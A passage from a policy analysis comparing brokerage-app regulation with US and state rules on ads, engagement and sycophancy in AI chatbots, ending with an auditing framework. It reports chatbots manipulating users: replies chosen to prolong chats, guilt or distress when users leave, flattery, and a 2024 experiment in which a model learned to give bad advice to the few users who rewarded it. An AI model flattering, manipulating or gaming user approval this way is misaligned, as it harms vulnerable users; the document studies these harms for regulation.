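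The European Union banned payment for order flow in 2024 but allowed countries where it was already common to exempt their brokers for domestic customers until the end of June 2026. Germany, home to several free brokers, used the exemption. The full ban has been in force for only five months, which is too short to say much about its effects on fees or trading. US regulators considered a ban in 2021 but never proposed one.

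The main proposals to ban ads in AI products are meant to protect minors. Sen. Edward Markey's office says the Youth AI Privacy Act, as introduced in March 2026, would stop chatbots from showing minors any ads. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, Markey had also questioned seven large AI companies about their safeguards on advertising. OpenAI says it already doesn't show ads to users it believes are minors, so a ban would mainly make that policy mandatory and extend it to competitors.

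A few rules also protect adults. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists a Utah law on mental health chatbots among those that restrict ads in conversations and the use of chat logs for advertising. The law requires these chatbots to label ads and, with limited exceptions, bars companies from using what someone has confided to decide what to sell them. This directly addresses Zoë Hitzig's worry about ChatGPT, but only for products that offer something like therapy.

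A ban on all ads in AI assistants would hurt poorer users more than a ban on payment for order flow (PFOF) hurts small investors, because a long answer costs more to provide than a stock trade. In the *Monetizing Intelligence* model, a complete ban would cut off the users who get useful service only because of ads, so a moderate limit can be better for users as a whole. However, the model leaves out competition and cross-subsidy, and companies such as Anthropic offer a free plan without ads. Ads make up about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, so a ban today would probably make ChatGPT's free plan less generous rather than end it.

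A ban would also have to cover more than ads. A company that could not sell ads might instead take a commission on the hotels its assistant books, which would give it a stronger reason to influence the assistant's answers than selling labeled ads below them does. British brokers' use of crypto is a warning of this risk.

### Limits on features

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. If a firm used such technology to interact with investors in a way that put its own interests first, it would have had to eliminate or neutralize the effect rather than just disclose the conflict. The proposal covered almost any method that predicts or guides investment behavior, and critics pointed out that this could include a simple spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals, so nobody knows whether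 it would have reduced trading.

In *Gamification Revisited*, Canada's Ontario Securities Commission suggests that regulators consider limiting four features: points for trading, lists of the most-traded stocks, social feeds and copy trading. Each increased trading or moved it toward promoted stocks in the commission's experiments. The commission left out leaderboards, which had reduced trading. Choosing features by their measured effects is sensible, but the experiments used play money and lasted only a few minutes, so they are weak evidence for a permanent ban.

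Tierney and another law professor, Kyle Langvardt, object to what they call "confetti regulation", meaning direct control of an app's design. One problem is deciding what to prohibit. A notification that a stock has fallen 5 percent may prompt a needless trade, while one confirming that an order has gone through is useful. Another is that a company can redesign a feature faster than a regulator can rewrite a rule.

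Langvardt and Tierney worry more about the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. US courts have treated video games and computer code as speech. A broker could argue that confetti expresses approval of trading, and that a ban on it in trading apps singles out this message. If a court agreed, the government would have to meet a very demanding legal test. If the government lost, other securities rules might also be weakened, since many of them control what firms may say. Langvardt and Tierney recommend that regulators target the business model or apply general duties, such as the one against churning, instead of regulating the software.

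Rules against confetti may also target the wrong feature. In remarks to the SEC's investor committee, Tierney was more concerned about an app that learns which prompts make a particular person trade and then sends more of them. Chai's chatbot similarly chose replies by predicting whether people would keep talking, although it learned from users as a group.

States have nonetheless begun to regulate how chatbots hold people's attention. California's first companion-chatbot law, passed in 2025, relied mostly on notices and safety procedures. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that it lacked the stronger bans on manipulative techniques that Washington and Oregon adopted in March 2026. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reasonable measures against techniques that create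 or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It lists eight, including these:

- excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use
- romantic behavior
- simulated distress or guilt when the user wants to leave
- prompts to come back for companionship
- requests for purchases that the minor supposedly needs to make to keep the relationship going.

The list matches much of what researchers found in companion apps, but some techniques are hard to classify. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the reply that kept people chatting longest hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which involves no distress or guilt. The rule might cover this as discouraging a break, which is also on the list, or it might not cover it at all. The rule also applies only if the company knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors, so it doesn't protect a lonely adult.

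California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 over concern that its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). He signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

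The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the version of the bill that legislators considered in July. That version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change, and barred product ads during children's chats. A time limit is much easier to check than a ban on clinginess, but it applies equally to an hour of algebra help and an hour of romantic role-play.

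That version also defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Flattery would have broken the rule only if it was also likely to substantially impair the child's ability to decide for themselves. This definition nearly writes the argument about incentives into law. Proving the purpose would require the company's internal records, and proving the effect would require comparing the chatbot with a less flattering model. The definition would also miss flattery that impairs a child's judgment but doesn't increase use.

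Rules for minors also create a problem because companies have to know who is a minor. In Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that separate rules for minors will lead companies to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone. It would rather give all users the same privacy protections. Writing for the group in *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote*, McKinney (2026) calls the Youth AI Privacy Act a threat to free speech as well. Supporters reply that the bill doesn't require the kind of age checks that have led courts to strike down similar laws.

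A chatbot's words look more like speech than the confetti animations in brokerage apps do. Laws that restrict a chatbot's praise or affection may therefore face a harder constitutional test than Langvardt and Tierney feared for rules on brokers. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

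### Where US action on AI stands

No federal law specifically regulates ads in AI assistants. The AI Advertising Disclosure Act is still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Youth AI Privacy Act on August 5, 2026, but EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee weakened or removed some provisions, including the right of individuals to sue. The committee also approved the CHATBOT Act, which relies more on parental controls. Its *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) names rewards, nudges and notifications as features that can keep children hooked. Each bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January.

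Congress now looks less likely to override state rules on AI and privacy. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, reports that November's elections upended Republican plans for a federal law that would do so.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* recounts that the FTC began a study of companion chatbots in September 2025, asking companies about safety testing, minors' access and how the companies use personal information. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate consumer protection investigation, and Axios reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't mean that the FTC has found a company broke the law. Anthropic sells no ads, which suggests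 that the investigation isn't mainly about advertising.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for younger users. No court has ruled on these claims. The suits could still matter for the argument about incentives, because they may uncover internal records of how OpenAI weighed usage against safety when it released models.

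### Promises, and what an auditor would need to measure

A voluntary promise worked poorly in the brokerage industry. Robinhood said it would update its main web page if its revenue from payment for order flow stopped being negligible, then took years to do so. Paying a broker directly doesn't guarantee better treatment either, since the account with the worst prices in the trading experiment charged a commission.

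An ad-free AI plan removes the ads and the chance of a sponsored click, but if subscribers get the same model as everyone else, it can't protect them from anything the model learned in training. Anthropic's refusal to sell ads is a stronger promise because it covers all its users, though the company can reconsider it. OpenAI's published principles have some legal force because the FTC can treat a false statement to consumers as deceptive. But someone would first have to show that the statement was false, and while outsiders can check whether an ad has a label, they can't check whether OpenAI optimizes for time spent or whether ads have influenced its answers.

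An outside auditor with access to the company's systems could check both, and would need several kinds of evidence.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training signals | List every reward signal and its weight, then train comparison models without clicks or usage data | Whether users' approval makes the model more flattering |
| Launch criteria | Compare released models with rejected ones, and read the reasons for each decision | Whether higher usage outweighed a failed safety test or staff concerns |
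| Sponsorship | Ask the same questions with and without a sponsor, choosing sponsors at random | How often payment changes a recommendation |
| Questions to the user | Compare what the assistant asks before it recommends anything | Whether it avoids a sponsor's weak points |
| Ads in general | Compare models trained with and without data on ad clicks | Whether the model encourages buying without favoring a brand |
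| Long-term effects | Leave a feature off for a random group of users for several months | Whether the feature increases regret, lost sleep or cancellations |

The launch criteria may be the most revealing and the easiest to examine. In April 2025 an auditor could have seen, without knowing future ad revenue, that OpenAI had no sycophancy test, that some of its testers were uneasy and that users had responded favorably to the new version. An auditor should also look at staff targets, such as OpenAI's goal for daily users, because a target can influence a release even if the company never trains on usage data.

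Testing whether sponsorship changes an assistant's recommendations requires many answers. Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel 30 percent of the time without a sponsor and 35 percent with one. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 1,400 answers with the sponsor and 1,400 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 100 of each, the auditor would probably miss it, even though a difference of that size would change 50,000 recommendations across a million travelers.

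Averages can also hide harm to a few people. In the 2024 experiment with simulated users, the model learned to give bad advice to the 2 percent of users who rewarded it while treating everyone else normally. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with such users. An auditor would therefore have to seek out conversations with people who seem dependent or easily influenced, which raises privacy problems.

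The OSC recommends that regulators collect data from trading apps and that the apps run their own A/B tests of how features affect customers. AI companies already run such tests before a release, so they could add measures of regret or later cancellations with little extra work. Letting outsiders see the results is harder. The July version of SB 1119 required annual independent audits. The reports would go to the state's attorney general and otherwise stay confidential, though qualified researchers could get access to anonymized, combined data. This would help the state enforce the law, but parents couldn't use the reports to choose a safer chatbot.
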